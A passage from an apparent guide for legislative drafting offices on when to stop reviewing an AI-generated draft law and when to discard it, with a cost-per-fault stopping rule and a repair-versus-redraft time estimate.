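The estimate helps reviewers decide when to stop. Suppose another review takes ten hours at $300 an hour and has a two-thirds chance of finding the one remaining fault. The review is worth doing if that fault would cost more than $3,000 / 0.67, or about $4,500. Most faults in a law that binds a whole city would cost more than that. But the calculation gets less reliable with each round, because the faults that remain are the ones this kind of reviewer misses. After two lawyers have found no faults, a meter installer is probably a better next reviewer than a third lawyer.

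The office should write down its stopping rule before it starts checking, or it will simply stop when the deadline arrives. A reasonable rule is to stop when the latest full review of the final text has found no problem that changes anyone's rights or duties, and a named person has accepted every open question.

### When to refuse a draft

Sometimes it is better to put the AI draft aside and start again from the sponsor's instructions. An office could do this in any of these cases:

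1. The sponsor can't explain what several provisions are for, and nobody kept the prompt.
2. More than one of the cited authorities is invented.
3. Correcting faults keeps creating new ones.
4. Repair would take longer than drafting, as one adviser to the House's legislative counsel said it does there.

On a long bill, an attorney can estimate early whether repairing the draft will take longer than writing a new one. If the first 5 of 40 sections take 4 hours to repair, the other 35 will take about 28 more at that rate. If a new draft would take 20 hours, the attorney should start again. The 4 hours already spent shouldn't affect the decision.

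There is a good case against refusing a draft too readily. A bad draft can still show what a sponsor wants and may contain a useful idea, like the 30-day deadline that Rosário kept. A new draft will also have faults and has to go through the same eight steps.

Refusing AI drafts may also lead people to hide their use of AI. First Branch Forecast argues that demanding absolute certainty from a tool severely limits its uses, and that people who can't get what they need from official sources will look elsewhere. The tool in question was software that matches similar bills, and a reader can judge a match by comparing the two texts. A draft law is harder to judge, so it deserves a stricter standard. But people may also look for ways around a drafting office. If an office turns away every AI draft, sponsors will stop mentioning the AI, and the office will lose the prompt, which it needs for step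 1. The office should refuse drafts for faults it can list, and include the list with the refusal.
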